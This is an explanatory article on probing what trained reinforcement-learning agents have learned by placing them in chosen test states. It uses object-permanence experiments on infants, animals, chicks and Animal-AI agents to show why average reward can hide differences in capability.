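# Testing what a learned agent has acquired by placing it in chosen test states

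## What average reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward. The program acts, its environment returns a number that scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that higher numbers become more common. Researchers have used it to train programs to play Go and video games and to control robots. They usually judge the finished program by its average score, which measures how well it does in the situations it happens to meet. Two programs can reach the same average after learning different things, so the average does not show what a program has learned.

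Comparative psychologists have faced a similar problem with animals for about a century. They build a situation by hand, put the animal in it, and infer from its choice what the animal can do. Researchers can test a trained program the same way.

### A creature, a room and some food

A simulated creature searches a room for food. The creature is the *agent*, the system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its observations are images from a front-facing camera, and its actions are moving and turning. The *state* is the full arrangement of the room at one moment, including whatever is outside the camera's view. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on its observations so far. Each search is an *episode*, which ends when the creature reaches the food or time runs out. The *reward* is a number the environment sends after each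 action, in this room 1 for reaching the food and 0 otherwise. The *average reward* is the total reward per episode, averaged over many episodes. Here it equals the share of episodes in which the creature reached the food.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, uses "average reward" only for tasks that never end and "return" for tasks divided into episodes, so the quantity just defined would be a mean return in its terms.

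Real test environments look much like this room. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes an arena where the agent is a sphere with one camera and the food is a green or gold ball. The agent loses a small amount of reward at each step, 1/T in an episode of T steps, so its total reward depends on both whether it found the food and how quickly.

An observation can leave out part of the state. Suppose the food rolls behind one of two identical screens while the creature watches. Once the food is out of sight, the camera image is the same whichever screen hides it, so the policy has to use earlier images to do better than guess.

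Screens are therefore useful for testing *object permanence*, which psychologists have long studied in children and animals. An agent has object permanence if it treats objects as continuing to exist while it cannot perceive them. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) defines it as both an understanding and a way of behaving, but an experimenter can directly observe only the behaviour.

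A *test state* is a situation that the experimenter chooses or builds to see what a trained agent does in it. A *behavioural probe* is one or more test states together with a rule for scoring the agent's choices. For the creature, a trial might count as correct if it looks first behind the screen that covers the food. A behavioural probe scores only actions, so reading the network's internal activity is a different kind of test.

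### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 episodes. The food stays in view in 900 of them. In the other 100, it goes behind one of two screens, each equally often, and the agent has time to search behind only one.

| | Food in view (900 episodes) | Food behind a screen (100 episodes) | All 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 810 (90%) | 95 (95%) | 905 (90.5%) |
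| Agent B | 855 (95%) | 50 (50%) | 905 (90.5%) |

When the food is behind a screen, agent B does no better than chance, while agent A goes to the correct screen almost every time. Agent A does worse when the food is in plain view, perhaps because it catches on corners. B's lead of 45 episodes with visible food cancels A's lead of 45 with hidden food, so the agents would seem equally capable to anyone who saw only their average rewards.

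Agent A's 95 successes show that something from before the food disappeared affects its choice of screen. B's count gives no evidence of such an effect. A's successes do not yet establish object permanence, because a simpler rule, such as heading for the place where the food was last in view, could produce the same choices.

The tie also depends on the mix of episodes, which can change the averages even if neither agent's policy changes. If the food went behind a screen in half of all episodes, A would average 92.5% and B 72.5%. If it did so in one episode in a hundred, B would average about 94.6% and A about 90.1%, and a team that picked the agent with the higher average would pick the one that guesses.

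The example generalises. Let f be the fraction of episodes in which the concept matters, and c the probability that a guess succeeds in them. Write v for the agent's success rate in all other episodes and h for its success rate in the critical ones. Then

average = (1 − f)v + fh.

Two agents with the same v can differ in h. One guesses in the critical episodes, so its h equals c. The other has the concept, and its h can be at most 1. Their averages differ by f(h − c), where h is the second agent's value, so the difference is at most f(1 − c). With f = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the difference is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point.

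A half-point difference in success rate is hard to detect. At a success rate of around 90%, the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent episodes is about 0.9 points, which is larger than the difference itself. An experimenter would need roughly 28,000 episodes from each agent for the difference to reach two standard errors. Ten episodes with the food behind a screen would be far more informative, since a guessing agent has one chance in 1,024 of choosing correctly in all ten.

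The bound assumes that every episode is worth the same, and it compares the capable agent with one that guesses. If food behind a screen gave ten times as much reward, the bound would be ten times as high. An agent that habitually went to the wrong screen would do worse than c, and the gap could then be as large as f. If the concept helps in episodes that looked irrelevant, those episodes also belong in f.

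The same arithmetic applies beyond agents and food. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) points out that a system can perform poorly for a group of people with few members in the test data while its overall score stays high. In this case, f is the group's share of the data.

### What the average is good for

Average reward is close to what training tries to raise, so it is a natural measure for comparing training methods. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it this way, plotting mean returns over 20 training runs on each of three video games. Its method adds an evaluator, a component that estimates how much reward a policy will collect. Returns stayed close to those of ordinary training when the evaluator learned alongside the policy, but fell when the evaluator was frozen. Average reward is enough for this comparison. The paper also examines how an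 agent trained on Space Invaders copes in a test state where a fireball is heading straight at it.

The average also predicts future performance well if future episodes come from the same mix as the 1,000 above. Either agent will then find the food in about 90.5% of them, so a user who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one agent over the other.

*ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that scores AI systems on programming-contest problems, strongly recommends average performance over the ratings that human contestants receive, because a single exceptional result can inflate a rating. It also advises looking at the distribution of results, which can show whether a system excels at a few types of problem or does well on all types. This defends averages only against ratings, and doesn't answer the objection that an average can hide how an agent performs in particular situations.

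Conditions often change. Beyret and colleagues point out that researchers mostly test agents on tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that agents with superhuman scores on those tasks may fail to generalise. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), on agents that protect computer networks, notes that average reward shows only how well an agent has optimised the function its designers wrote. It doesn't show whether they wrote the right one. If a designer mistakenly rewarded the creature for touching any screen, its average would rise as it learned to touch screens, and this would look like progress. The paper recommends measuring effects on the network, such as which hosts attackers hit and how often, and analysing where the agent acts.

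### The case against relying on aggregates

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) argues that, in AI evaluation generally, an aggregate score makes it hard to predict what a system will do in a particular situation. It also objects that researchers rarely publish the result for each test item, which would let others look for themselves. It cites an earlier analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full.

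Their main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. They add that its accuracy would rise sharply if it were tested only on light-skinned faces, even though its ability had not changed. The average rewards of agents A and B depend on the mix of episodes in the same way.

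A plain average also weights every task equally, a choice few people examine. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, a task on understanding sports counts as much toward the overall score as one on causal reasoning.

Another of their cases bears more directly on what a system has learned. An image classifier sorted pictures into categories such as "ship" and "horse" very accurately by relying on the backgrounds and on watermarks that named the source of the picture. Its accuracy could easily be mistaken for evidence that it had learned to recognize the objects themselves.

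Burnell and colleagues ask researchers to break results down by features of the problem that may affect performance, design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and release every recorded result. For agents, those records can include the sequence of actions as well as the total reward. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that labelling each test item takes labour, and that if analysts divide the data finely enough, some subsets will look striking by chance. They advise specifying the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

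Breaking down a trained agent's existing results helps only if they include enough episodes of the relevant situation. A breakdown would quickly expose agent B, because 100 of the 1,000 episodes had the food behind a screen. With f = 0.01 there would be only about ten such episodes, and if the food never went behind a screen there would be none to analyse. Burnell and colleagues point out that a random split of a large dataset does not guarantee that the test covers every relevant situation. They suggest designing tasks around specific concepts, and a test state is one such task.

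Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) renew the argument with larger systems in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their example is the language model DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. They argue that nobody can use this average to estimate the model's chance of solving a given problem, even one known to be very easy or very difficult, and that it is a poor guide to the model's performance on other mathematics benchmarks. They instead rate the demands of each problem on 18 scales and each model's abilities on the same scales. Across 15 models and 63 tasks, predictions from the demand ratings beat the baseline methods they tried, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks new to the predictor.

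Evidence from agents in food-finding arenas partly supports this. Burden and colleagues inferred agents' capabilities from their patterns of success across many tasks, then predicted how 68 competition entries would do on tasks held back from the model. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the model predicted results better than the agent's overall success rate did. When an agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails, its success rate already predicts most of its results, so a better model can add little.

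*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) takes up the complaint about unpublished results and supports it with an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items. One of its analyses covers a set of short puzzles from the bAbI benchmark that are supposed to test deduction. A typical puzzle states which animals fear which, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. When the puzzles were grouped by which models solved them, the groups largely followed the correct answer. The answer was "wolf" for 326 of the 329 puzzles in one group and "sheep" for all 240 in another. Models' scores therefore partly reflected a tendency to name particular animals, much as a creature that always goes to the left-hand screen would succeed only when that screen was correct.

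The paper also answers two objections. The first is that published test items may leak into training data. The paper replies that evaluators can hold some items back or delay their release. The Animal-AI competition similarly kept its tests secret until the end. The second objection is the extra work. The paper replies that the models have already produced the responses, so most of the remaining work is conversion and checking, but it acknowledges that a shared archive needs sustained effort.

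*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, asks evaluators to explain how their aggregate and subgroup results relate and what weights they chose. *Position* (2026), which advocates behavioural tests of AI agents, goes further and describes the sequence of an agent's actions as perhaps the most direct evidence of its strategy. Reading these sequences by eye is slow and subjective, so the paper calls for automated methods. A well-built test state also reduces this work, because the experimenter designs it so that a single choice by the agent distinguishes between the explanations of interest.

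### The order of work

The experimenter first states the claim, for example that the agent has object permanence, in a form that some choices would count as evidence against. The experimenter then builds the test state and places the trained agent in it. Next come control tasks, which have the same layout but don't require the concept, to check, for example, whether the agent can get round a screen at all. The experimenter counts choices over repeated trials and over several agents trained from scratch with different random seeds. If the counts and controls then support a capability, the experimenter infers it and words the result to match what the agent did.

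## Stating the concept so that a choice can count against it

Saying that an agent "has object permanence" is not enough to predict what it would choose. The definition that Burden and colleagues use, behaving as though unseen objects still exist, is closer to a prediction. To get an actual prediction, the experimenter picks a situation and works out what an agent behaving that way would do there.

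In one example, food rolls to the left behind an *occluder*, which is any wall, cup or screen that hides an object from the agent. An agent with object permanence should go left and look behind the occluder. But this prediction also assumes that the agent wants the food and can work out where it is from the path it took.

An agent that has the concept might still fail the test because it navigates badly and runs out of time, and one that lacks it might pass by repeating a movement that was rewarded in training, such as going forward a few steps and then turning left. Burden and colleagues call this the underdetermination of theory by behaviour, meaning that several explanations can fit the same action.

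A failure therefore counts against the concept only if the experimenter has other evidence that the agent wants the food, can reach it in time and can remember it for as long as it stays hidden. A success counts in favour of the concept only if an agent without it would probably have chosen differently. A *rival policy* is a simpler rule that would produce the same choices without the concept. One example is a habit of turning left, which the experimenter can detect by rolling the food to the right. When a simple rule and a concept explain an animal's behaviour equally well, comparative psychologists traditionally prefer the simple rule, following Morgan's canon.

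"Object permanence" also covers several claims that need separate tests. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, list three things an infant might realise about hidden objects: that they continue to exist, keep their features and positions, and still obey the same physical regularities as visible objects. A creature's choice of the correct screen is evidence about existence and position, but not about features. To test whether it also retains the size of the food, an experimenter could roll a large piece behind one screen and a small piece behind the other, and see which it goes to first.

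### Infants who search and infants who look

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget based his account of object permanence on infants' searches for hidden objects. He observed that infants younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy hidden under it, even though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for them the toy no longer existed.

Piaget had also seen younger infants do things that looked like object permanence. When they lost sight of a moving object, for instance, they looked further along its path. He did not accept this as evidence, because they might only be continuing a movement they had already begun. He was persuaded when older infants tried different ways to get at a hidden object. If a ball rolled behind a cushion and they could not reach it, they would lift the cushion, pull it aside or feel behind it.

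*Where's the cookie?*, a study of how monkeys track hidden food, describes what psychologists call the A-not-B error in children of 8 to 12 months. The children see an object in one place, watch it being hidden in another, and then look for it where they first saw it. Between 12 and 18 months, children can find an object after watching it go into several hiding places, but they still have trouble with *invisible displacement*, in which the object moves while out of sight. They master that between 18 and 24 months.

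The error shows that a child who finds a toy at A may be repeating a search that worked before, but not that the child lacks the concept. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, cite work that attributes such errors to poor memory for locations, interference from earlier trials, or difficulty stopping a repeated action. They also question what the younger infants' failure to search shows. To get a toy from under a cloth, an infant has to perform one action to make another possible, and Piaget himself found that infants begin to do this at about nine months.

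Their alternative did not require the infant to search. A wooden screen lay flat on the floor with a box standing behind it. The screen swung up and away from the infant like a drawbridge, hiding the box. In the "possible" event, it turned 120 degrees, stopped against the box and came back. In the "impossible" event, it turned the full 180 degrees, as if the box were gone, then returned to reveal the box still standing. The experimenters produced this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen.

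Infants first watched the full rotation repeatedly, with no box, until they lost interest. An infant who thought the box was still there should then look longer at the impossible event, because it was surprising. An infant for whom the box no longer existed should look longer at the possible event, because the shorter rotation was new.

The 21 infants, who averaged just under five and a half months old, looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004). They might have found a full rotation more interesting, so the experimenters tested another 22 infants with the box to one side, out of the screen's path. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full rotation first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-old infants understand that a hidden object continues to exist. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and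 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) used a similar method with even younger infants.

Looking time can support this conclusion only if longer looking means surprise. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) tested a different explanation. In the original experiment, every infant had grown used to the full rotation, so the impossible event also had the familiar movement. Bogartz and colleagues varied which event infants got used to. One group of their 36 infants saw a full rotation with no block, another saw the screen stop at a block, and a third saw it apparently pass through one. All the infants then saw those three events and a short rotation with no block. The researchers concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked.

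The 1985 control experiment is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the full rotation was just as familiar there and infants did not prefer it overall. But the disagreement is about what a long look means, and a search is easier to interpret. If an animal wants an object and goes to one of two hiding places, its choice is some indication of where it expects to find the object.

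### Cups and newly hatched chicks

The Primate Cognition Test Battery (Herrmann and colleagues, 2007) includes a search task of this kind. As Burden and colleagues describe it, an experimenter hides a reward under one of three identical upturned cups, and the animal may lift only one. A wrong choice ends the trial, so the animal cannot succeed by trial and error.

*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes a harder version. The experimenter moved a small opaque cup containing the reward under one or two of three larger cups and left the reward under one of them. A monkey could choose correctly by picking whichever cup the experimenter touched last. In a control condition, the experimenter also touched the larger cups that the small cup had not been under, so that this rule no longer led to the reward.

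Studying newly hatched chicks can help researchers tell whether an ability to deal with objects depends on learning. Human babies have had months of experience with objects by the time researchers can test them. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that are mobile soon after birth, points out that the evidence from babies fits both early learning and abilities that need no learning. With chicks, experimenters can control almost everything the animal has seen. Chicks also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they meet and trying to stay near it, so they have a reason to search for it.

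In experiments published in 2011, Chiandetti and Vallortigara imprinted chicks on an object and found that the chicks distinguished between screens that could hide it and screens that could not. If one screen is too low to hide the object, an animal that believes the object still exists has a reason to choose the other screen, even if it did not see where the object went.

Chicks did less well in other experiments. According to the review *Thinking chickens*, they were not as good at predicting where an imprinted ball would stop based on the direction it was moving before it disappeared. The review suggests that chickens often do better when the task involves a social partner, such as the red ball on which Chiandetti and Vallortigara's chicks had imprinted. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the chicks in the less successful experiments had also imprinted on the ball.

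Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, controlled experience much more tightly. They hatched 16 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with monitors on two opposite walls. They even provided the food as a heap of grain because a heap, unlike an object, does not hold its shape.

For four days, eight of the chicks saw a single virtual object move around a virtual room with nothing for the object to go behind. Testing began on the fifth day. A chick started each trial by walking up to the object, and two virtual screens then rose from the floor, one on each side. In some trials, the object moved behind one of the screens. In others, which tested invisible displacement, a screen slid to the centre, covered the object and carried it back to the side. Cameras recorded which screen the chick stayed near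 for the next two minutes.

The eight chicks had never before seen one object hide another. They averaged 1,351 trials each. All eight spent more of the first minute near the correct screen when the object had moved by itself, and seven did when the screen had carried it.

The other eight chicks spent their first four days watching an object go behind one of two screens and come back into view, thousands of times. The object always reappeared from behind the same screen for four chicks and from behind the opposite screen for the other four, as if it had teleported. In the test, the screens stayed up. If chicks simply learned where objects reappear, those from the teleporting world should have gone to the opposite screen. Instead, all eight spent more of the first minute near the screen the object had gone behind.

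Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and persists despite evidence against it. The second experiment had only four chicks per group, but each chick completed many trials, and their individual results were all in the same direction.

The forum post *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* accepts the results but offers a different explanation, which its author calls a hunch. An inborn mechanism in the brainstem may mark the place where something worth approaching was last seen. A chick with this mechanism would go to the screen the object went behind, whichever world the chick grew up in, so the second experiment cannot distinguish the mechanism from object permanence.

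The trials with the moving screen are more informative. The object was last in view at the centre of the room, yet most chicks went to the side where the screen had carried it. To account for this, the post proposes that the mark shifts with movement in the chick's field of view. Chicks from the teleporting world were not tested with a moving screen, so their results don't rule out even the simplest form of the explanation.

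If the mark followed hidden objects correctly in every situation, a chick that relied on it would satisfy the behavioural definition. The mechanism would then explain how chicks achieve object permanence, and would be an alternative only to the stronger claim that they understand something about objects. The definition can separate two explanations only if they predict different choices in some situation.

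### Rival policies for hidden food

An experimenter studying a creature that searches for hidden food can list the likely rival policies in advance and build a test state for each that could rule it out.

| Rival policy | Test state | Choice under the rival policy | Choice with object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go where the food was last in view | The lights go out while the food is rolling, and it ends up behind a wall | The place where the food was when the lights went out | Behind the wall |
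| Go behind the largest wall | The food goes behind the smaller of two walls, both big enough to hide it | The larger wall | The smaller wall |
| Repeat a turn that earned a reward | After several trials with food on the left, the food goes to the right | Left | Right |
| Keep facing the hiding place, then go forward | Once the food is out of sight, the experimenter turns the agent towards a different wall | The wall now in front | The wall that hides the food |
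| Search at random | The food drops into one of twelve holes, and the agent can enter only one | The correct hole about one time in twelve | The correct hole almost every time |

The last column applies only if the agent can do everything else the task requires. For instance, to search in the right place after a blackout, an agent must remember which way the food was moving and work out where it would have gone. An agent that searches in the wrong place may still expect the food to exist but not know where it is.

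The policy of facing the hiding place is easy to overlook. Suppose the creature turns to follow the food as it rolls behind a screen. When the food disappears, the creature is already facing the correct screen and only has to go forward. Its network need not store anything, because the direction of its body records where the food went. If the room has two identical screens, the camera image doesn't show which one hides the food until the creature turns toward it.

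Baillargeon and colleagues discuss a policy similar to this one in infants. Earlier research had found that five-month-olds reach for an object after the room goes dark. This could mean that they know the object is still there, or they may only be completing a reach that they began while the lights were on. Turning the agent after the food disappears breaks the link between its posture and the hiding place. The agent should be able to see the turn, or see landmarks afterwards. Otherwise, even an agent with object permanence could lose track of which wall was which.

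How much a choice counts depends on how much its probability differs between the two explanations. Suppose an agent with object permanence goes to the correct wall 90% of the time. If both walls are the same size, an agent that prefers the largest wall has no reason to choose either one and is right half the time. Each correct choice is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable under object permanence as under a preference for the largest wall.

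Now suppose the food goes behind the smaller wall, and the rival agent picks the larger one 90% of the time. A correct choice is then 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable under object permanence as under the rival explanation. One such choice is stronger evidence than three correct choices between equal walls, which together give a ratio of about 5.8. If both explanations predict the same choice with the same probability, the ratio is 1, and no number of trials will distinguish them.

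The drawbridge experiment had this advantage because the two explanations it was designed to compare each predicted longer looks at a different event. It was less able to rule out the preference for familiar movement, which also predicted longer looks at the impossible event.

### A battery built around the alternatives

O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence in Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites), released in 2022, applies this reasoning systematically in the simulated arenas of the Animal-AI environment. Burden and colleagues report that it has over 13,000 task instances that require object permanence and over 250,000 basic ones that do not. The basic tasks help to identify agents that fail for reasons other than a lack of object permanence. Researchers who test a chimpanzee can usually assume that it values food and can move towards it, but they cannot safely assume either about a trained agent.

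In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared trained agents with children on three families of tasks from the battery. Each family tests cases where an object disappears independently of the agent's actions, rather than because the agent turns away from it.

| Family | What happens | Tests that need object permanence | Controls that do not |
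|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Food falls into one of three walled areas, each with its own ramp | 1,512 | 432 |
| Grid | Food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor | 192 | 240 |
| Chick | Food rolls to one side and may go behind a wall, sometimes during a blackout | 126 | 1,454 |

The cup family adapts the primate task. A ramp lets the agent into an area but not out again, which makes this a *forced choice*, where the agent cannot try another option after committing to one. Without that restriction, an agent searching at random could eventually reach the food and score the same as one that knew where to look. The controls use transparent walls or no walls, so the food stays in view.

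The grid family has more possible hiding places, which makes a lucky guess less likely. The agent watches from the top of a large ramp and then has to go down to the correct hole. In the controls, the holes are too shallow to hide the food.

The chick family draws on Chiandetti and Vallortigara's experiments. While the food rolls, the agent cannot move or turn to follow it. In the blackout tasks, the lights go out while the food is still equally far from the two sides of the arena. When they come back on, the agent has to infer where the food is. It may be able to use the food's direction of travel, the presence of only one wall, or the fact that one of two walls is too low to hide anything.

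Voudouris and colleagues consider it important to use the primate and chick tasks together because each can reveal a policy that the other would not. An agent that goes where the food was last in view can do well on the cup tasks, because that is the entrance to the correct area. After a blackout, the same policy sends the agent to the wrong place, and Burden and colleagues note that in the chick tasks it would lead the agent into lava, which ends in failure.

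An agent that heads for the largest wall can pass many of the chick tasks, especially if only one wall is big enough to hide the food. This policy doesn't help in the cup tasks, where the three walls are equally wide, or in the grid tasks, which have no walls. An agent that does well on both families is therefore unlikely to be following either policy alone.

A network could still succeed on much of both families by learning to combine the two policies, going to the last visible location after an ordinary disappearance and to the largest wall after a blackout. An experimenter could test for this combination with a blackout followed by two equal walls, where only the food's earlier direction of travel shows which one to choose. The two families exclude the policies their designers had in mind, but an experimenter who suspects another policy needs a new test state.

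The battery varies how long the food stays hidden, how many hiding places there are, how far away and how large the food is, whether it is on the left or right, and the colour of the walls, any of which might affect a choice. If an agent had learned to approach walls of a certain colour, its results would vary with wall colour.

Burden and colleagues describe four difficulties that shaped the test-bed. Researchers usually discuss object permanence as present or absent, and it is hard to say what would count as a greater or lesser degree of it. It also depends on other abilities, including working memory and spatial cognition, so a single task tests several abilities at once. Some features do not apply to every task; for example, a task with no occluder has no occluder colour. Some kinds of task are also much more common than others.

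Because the test families differ so much in size, a total score alone could be misleading. In the selection Voudouris and colleagues used, the cup and grid families make up 1,704 of the 1,830 tests that need object permanence. An agent that always went where the food was last in view, and made no other mistakes, could pass 93% of the tests while failing every one in the chick family.

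## Building the test state and placing the agent in it

To test whether an agent heads for the food or for the largest wall, an experimenter has to build a scene with exact positions and times. In a simulator, this mostly means writing a text file. One example is the Animal-AI Environment, which Beyret and colleagues designed for copying animal experiments. A 2025 paper by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues describes a later version. The arena is a fenced square, 40 units on each side, and the agent is one unit across. The experimenter lists every object's position, size, rotation and colour in a configuration file, and the program builds the arena from the list.

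Other settings control the episode. The *time limit* is the number of steps before the episode ends, and the *pass mark* is the total reward that counts as success. A *freeze* holds the agent still for a chosen number of steps at the start while everything else keeps moving. The agent loses no reward during the freeze. In a *lights-out* period, the program sets every pixel of the agent's camera image to zero, so the agent sees only black while objects keep moving.

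### One hidden-food trial

The following trial uses most of these settings. Positions run from 0 to 40, with x measured from left to right and z from front to back.

| Item | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | x = 20, z = 5, facing the back | It starts equally far from both ends of the wall |
| Wall | Opaque, 4 units high, from x = 6 to x = 34 at z = 25 | It hides the food |
| Partition | Opaque, from the middle of the wall to the back fence | The agent has to go round one end of the wall or the other |
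| Food | Worth 1, one unit across, 8 units above the floor at x = 12, z = 30 | It falls behind the left half of the wall |
| Freeze | 100 steps | The food lands before the agent can move |
| Time limit | 500 steps | The agent has time to reach the food |

The trial then runs as follows.

1. The experimenter loads the file, clears whatever the agent's network has stored from earlier episodes, and starts the episode.
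2. The frozen agent sees the wall ahead of it and the food in the air beyond, left of centre.
3. The food falls out of view behind the wall and comes to rest.
4. The freeze continues. The camera image shows only the wall, and would look the same if the food had fallen on the right.
5. The freeze ends. At each step, the agent can stay still, move forwards or backwards, turn six degrees, or move and turn together.
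6. The experimenter records the agent's position at every step. The choice is correct if the agent passes the left end of the wall (x below 6) before it passes the right end (x above 34).
7. The episode ends when the agent touches the food or runs out of time. The experimenter then runs the mirror image, with the food on the right.

The pass mark cannot replace the scoring rule in step 6. After the freeze, the agent loses 1/500 of a point per step, so if it reaches the food in 200 steps, it finishes with 1 − 200/500 = 0.6. An agent that searches on the right, finds nothing and comes back might take 350 steps and finish with 0.3. Both agents pass if the pass mark is 0. A pass mark of 0.5 would fail the agent that searched on the wrong side, but it would also fail one that went to the correct side slowly. The experimenter could make the trial a forced choice by putting a "death zone", which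 ends the episode on contact, behind the wall on the side without food.

An agent that goes to where the food was last visible would also pass, because the food disappears above the left half of the wall. The experimenter would need to add a blackout, as in the chick tasks, to rule out that policy.

### Playing the hiding to the agent

It would be simpler to start the episode at step 5, with the food already behind the wall. For an agent with memory, this would ruin the test. Write o_t for the agent's observation at step t and m_t for what its network has stored by then. At each step, the network updates its memory and uses it to choose an action:

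m_t = f(m_(t−1), o_t), and a_t = π(m_t).

If the episode starts after the food has fallen, the agent's memory is empty and it can only guess, whatever it has learned. A person who arrived that late would also have to guess. For an agent built on a language model, the conversation so far takes the place of the earlier images.

Some agents have very short memories. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a game-playing agent whose network received the current screen and the three before it. If an object was out of sight in all four screens, such an agent could choose correctly only if something still visible, such as the agent's own position, depended on where the object had gone.

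The trial above solves the problem by freezing the agent while the food falls. Its memory then contains real images of the event, and its heading does not indicate where the food went. But during the freeze the network keeps choosing actions that have no effect, which is new to an agent trained without freezes. Some networks also receive their last action as an input, and these would get "forward" with an unchanged image. If the agent behaves oddly after its release, the freeze could be the cause. A few frozen trials with the food in plain view would help show whether it is.

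The experimenter can instead choose the agent's actions for a while and then hand over control. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) did this with agents trained to play Super Mario Bros. It replayed a list of actions from the start of a level and let the agent take over at a chosen moment. Scripted actions can produce events that a freeze cannot, such as the agent walking past a screen and turning its back on the food.

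If the agent has memory, its network must also receive the images while the script runs, or it will take over with nothing in memory. Its history will still include moves it would not have made, and the last of these moves may leave it facing one of the answers. In a partly random environment, the same script can also lead to different scenes. Tappler and colleagues ran every test several times and treated a script as invalid if it consistently ended the game before the agent could take over.

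Some simulators can also save an episode partway through and restart it from there. This requires the simulator's full state, not just a picture of the scene. In Animal-AI, for instance, the full state includes the agent's heading, the speed of each object and which objects are touching. The experimenter also has to save the network's memory at the same step. The experimenter can then continue the episode from that step in different ways. For example, an episode saved just before the lights go out can continue with ten dark steps or with a hundred.

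The agent's memory may not match the scene in which it restarts. Suppose the memory holds images of the food falling on the left, and the experimenter moves the food to the right before restarting. The agent goes left, and the experimenter counts an error, even though the choice fits everything the agent observed. Trials that restart from the same memory also share a history, so they provide less information than the same number of fresh episodes.

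### Varying how long the object stays hidden

Lengthening the freeze after the food has landed makes the agent remember for longer without changing anything else in the scene. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the delay this way in *Towards mental time travel* to compare memory designs. Their agent was held in place in a simulated room, facing three boxes. One at a time, an object jumped out of each box three times and went back in, and a delay of 0, 10, 20 or 30 seconds followed. Then the lids closed and the agent could move.

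The agent first had to turn until the boxes were out of view, which earned it a reward of 0.3. It then received an instruction to go to the box holding a particular object, such as a duck, and earned a reward of 1 for choosing correctly. Because it had to turn away, it could not succeed just by facing the right box and going forward. With 30-second delays, the first object had been out of sight for at least a minute and a half when the lids closed.

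| Type of memory | Correct with no delay | Correct with 30-second delays |
|---|---|---|
| Searches summaries of past events, then looks at the relevant ones in detail | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Looks back over a fixed window of past steps (TransformerXL) | 82.2% | 46.1% |
| Compresses the past into a fixed set of numbers (LSTM) | 33.2% | 34.8% |

An agent that picked a box at random would be right a third of the time. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The TransformerXL runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 28.7 points without delays and 20.0 points with the long delays. The scores are now dated, and later memory designs may do better.

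Lampinen and colleagues trained the agents on this task, so the scores show which designs could learn it, not whether an agent had acquired object permanence from other experience. The comparison between delays is more informative. The TransformerXL agents usually found the object when there was no added delay, even though it was already out of sight, so their failures after long delays look more like a limit of memory than a missing concept. The LSTM agents were at chance even in the easiest version, so they could have failed for any number of reasons.

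### States the agent reaches, avoids or could never reach

A hand-built scene may be unlike anything in the agent's training. Witty and colleagues divide states into three classes by how the agent could reach them from its usual starting point.

| Class | Definition | How Witty and colleagues produced such states |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The agent reaches the state by following its own policy | They let the trained agent play |
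| Off-policy | Some other way of playing leads to the state, but the agent's own policy does not | They took over from human players or other agents, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions |
| Unreachable | No way of playing leads to the state, though the rules of the game still cover it | They edited the game before play began |

In practice, a state counts as on-policy or reachable only if its probability is above some small threshold. The condition about the rules excludes states such as a screen of random pixels, which no one would expect an agent to handle.

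Witty and colleagues tested agents on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns reward the first time it covers each segment, while avoiding five enemies. Every game starts the same way, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so they could move the player or an enemy, remove enemies, add a segment, or mark segments as already covered.

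The agent's estimates of future reward were close to what it collected from the usual start, but consistently too high in off-policy states. In positions taken from human games, an agent trained with 50 random actions at the start of each episode collected almost twice as much reward as the ordinary agent, which suggests that the ordinary agent was missing reward it could have collected.

The worst results came from unreachable states that looked like easy variations. When Witty and colleagues marked one to four segments as covered, or started the player somewhere else, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segments. In one example, marking one segment as covered in advance left the agent closer to finishing the level but cut its reward to about a tenth.

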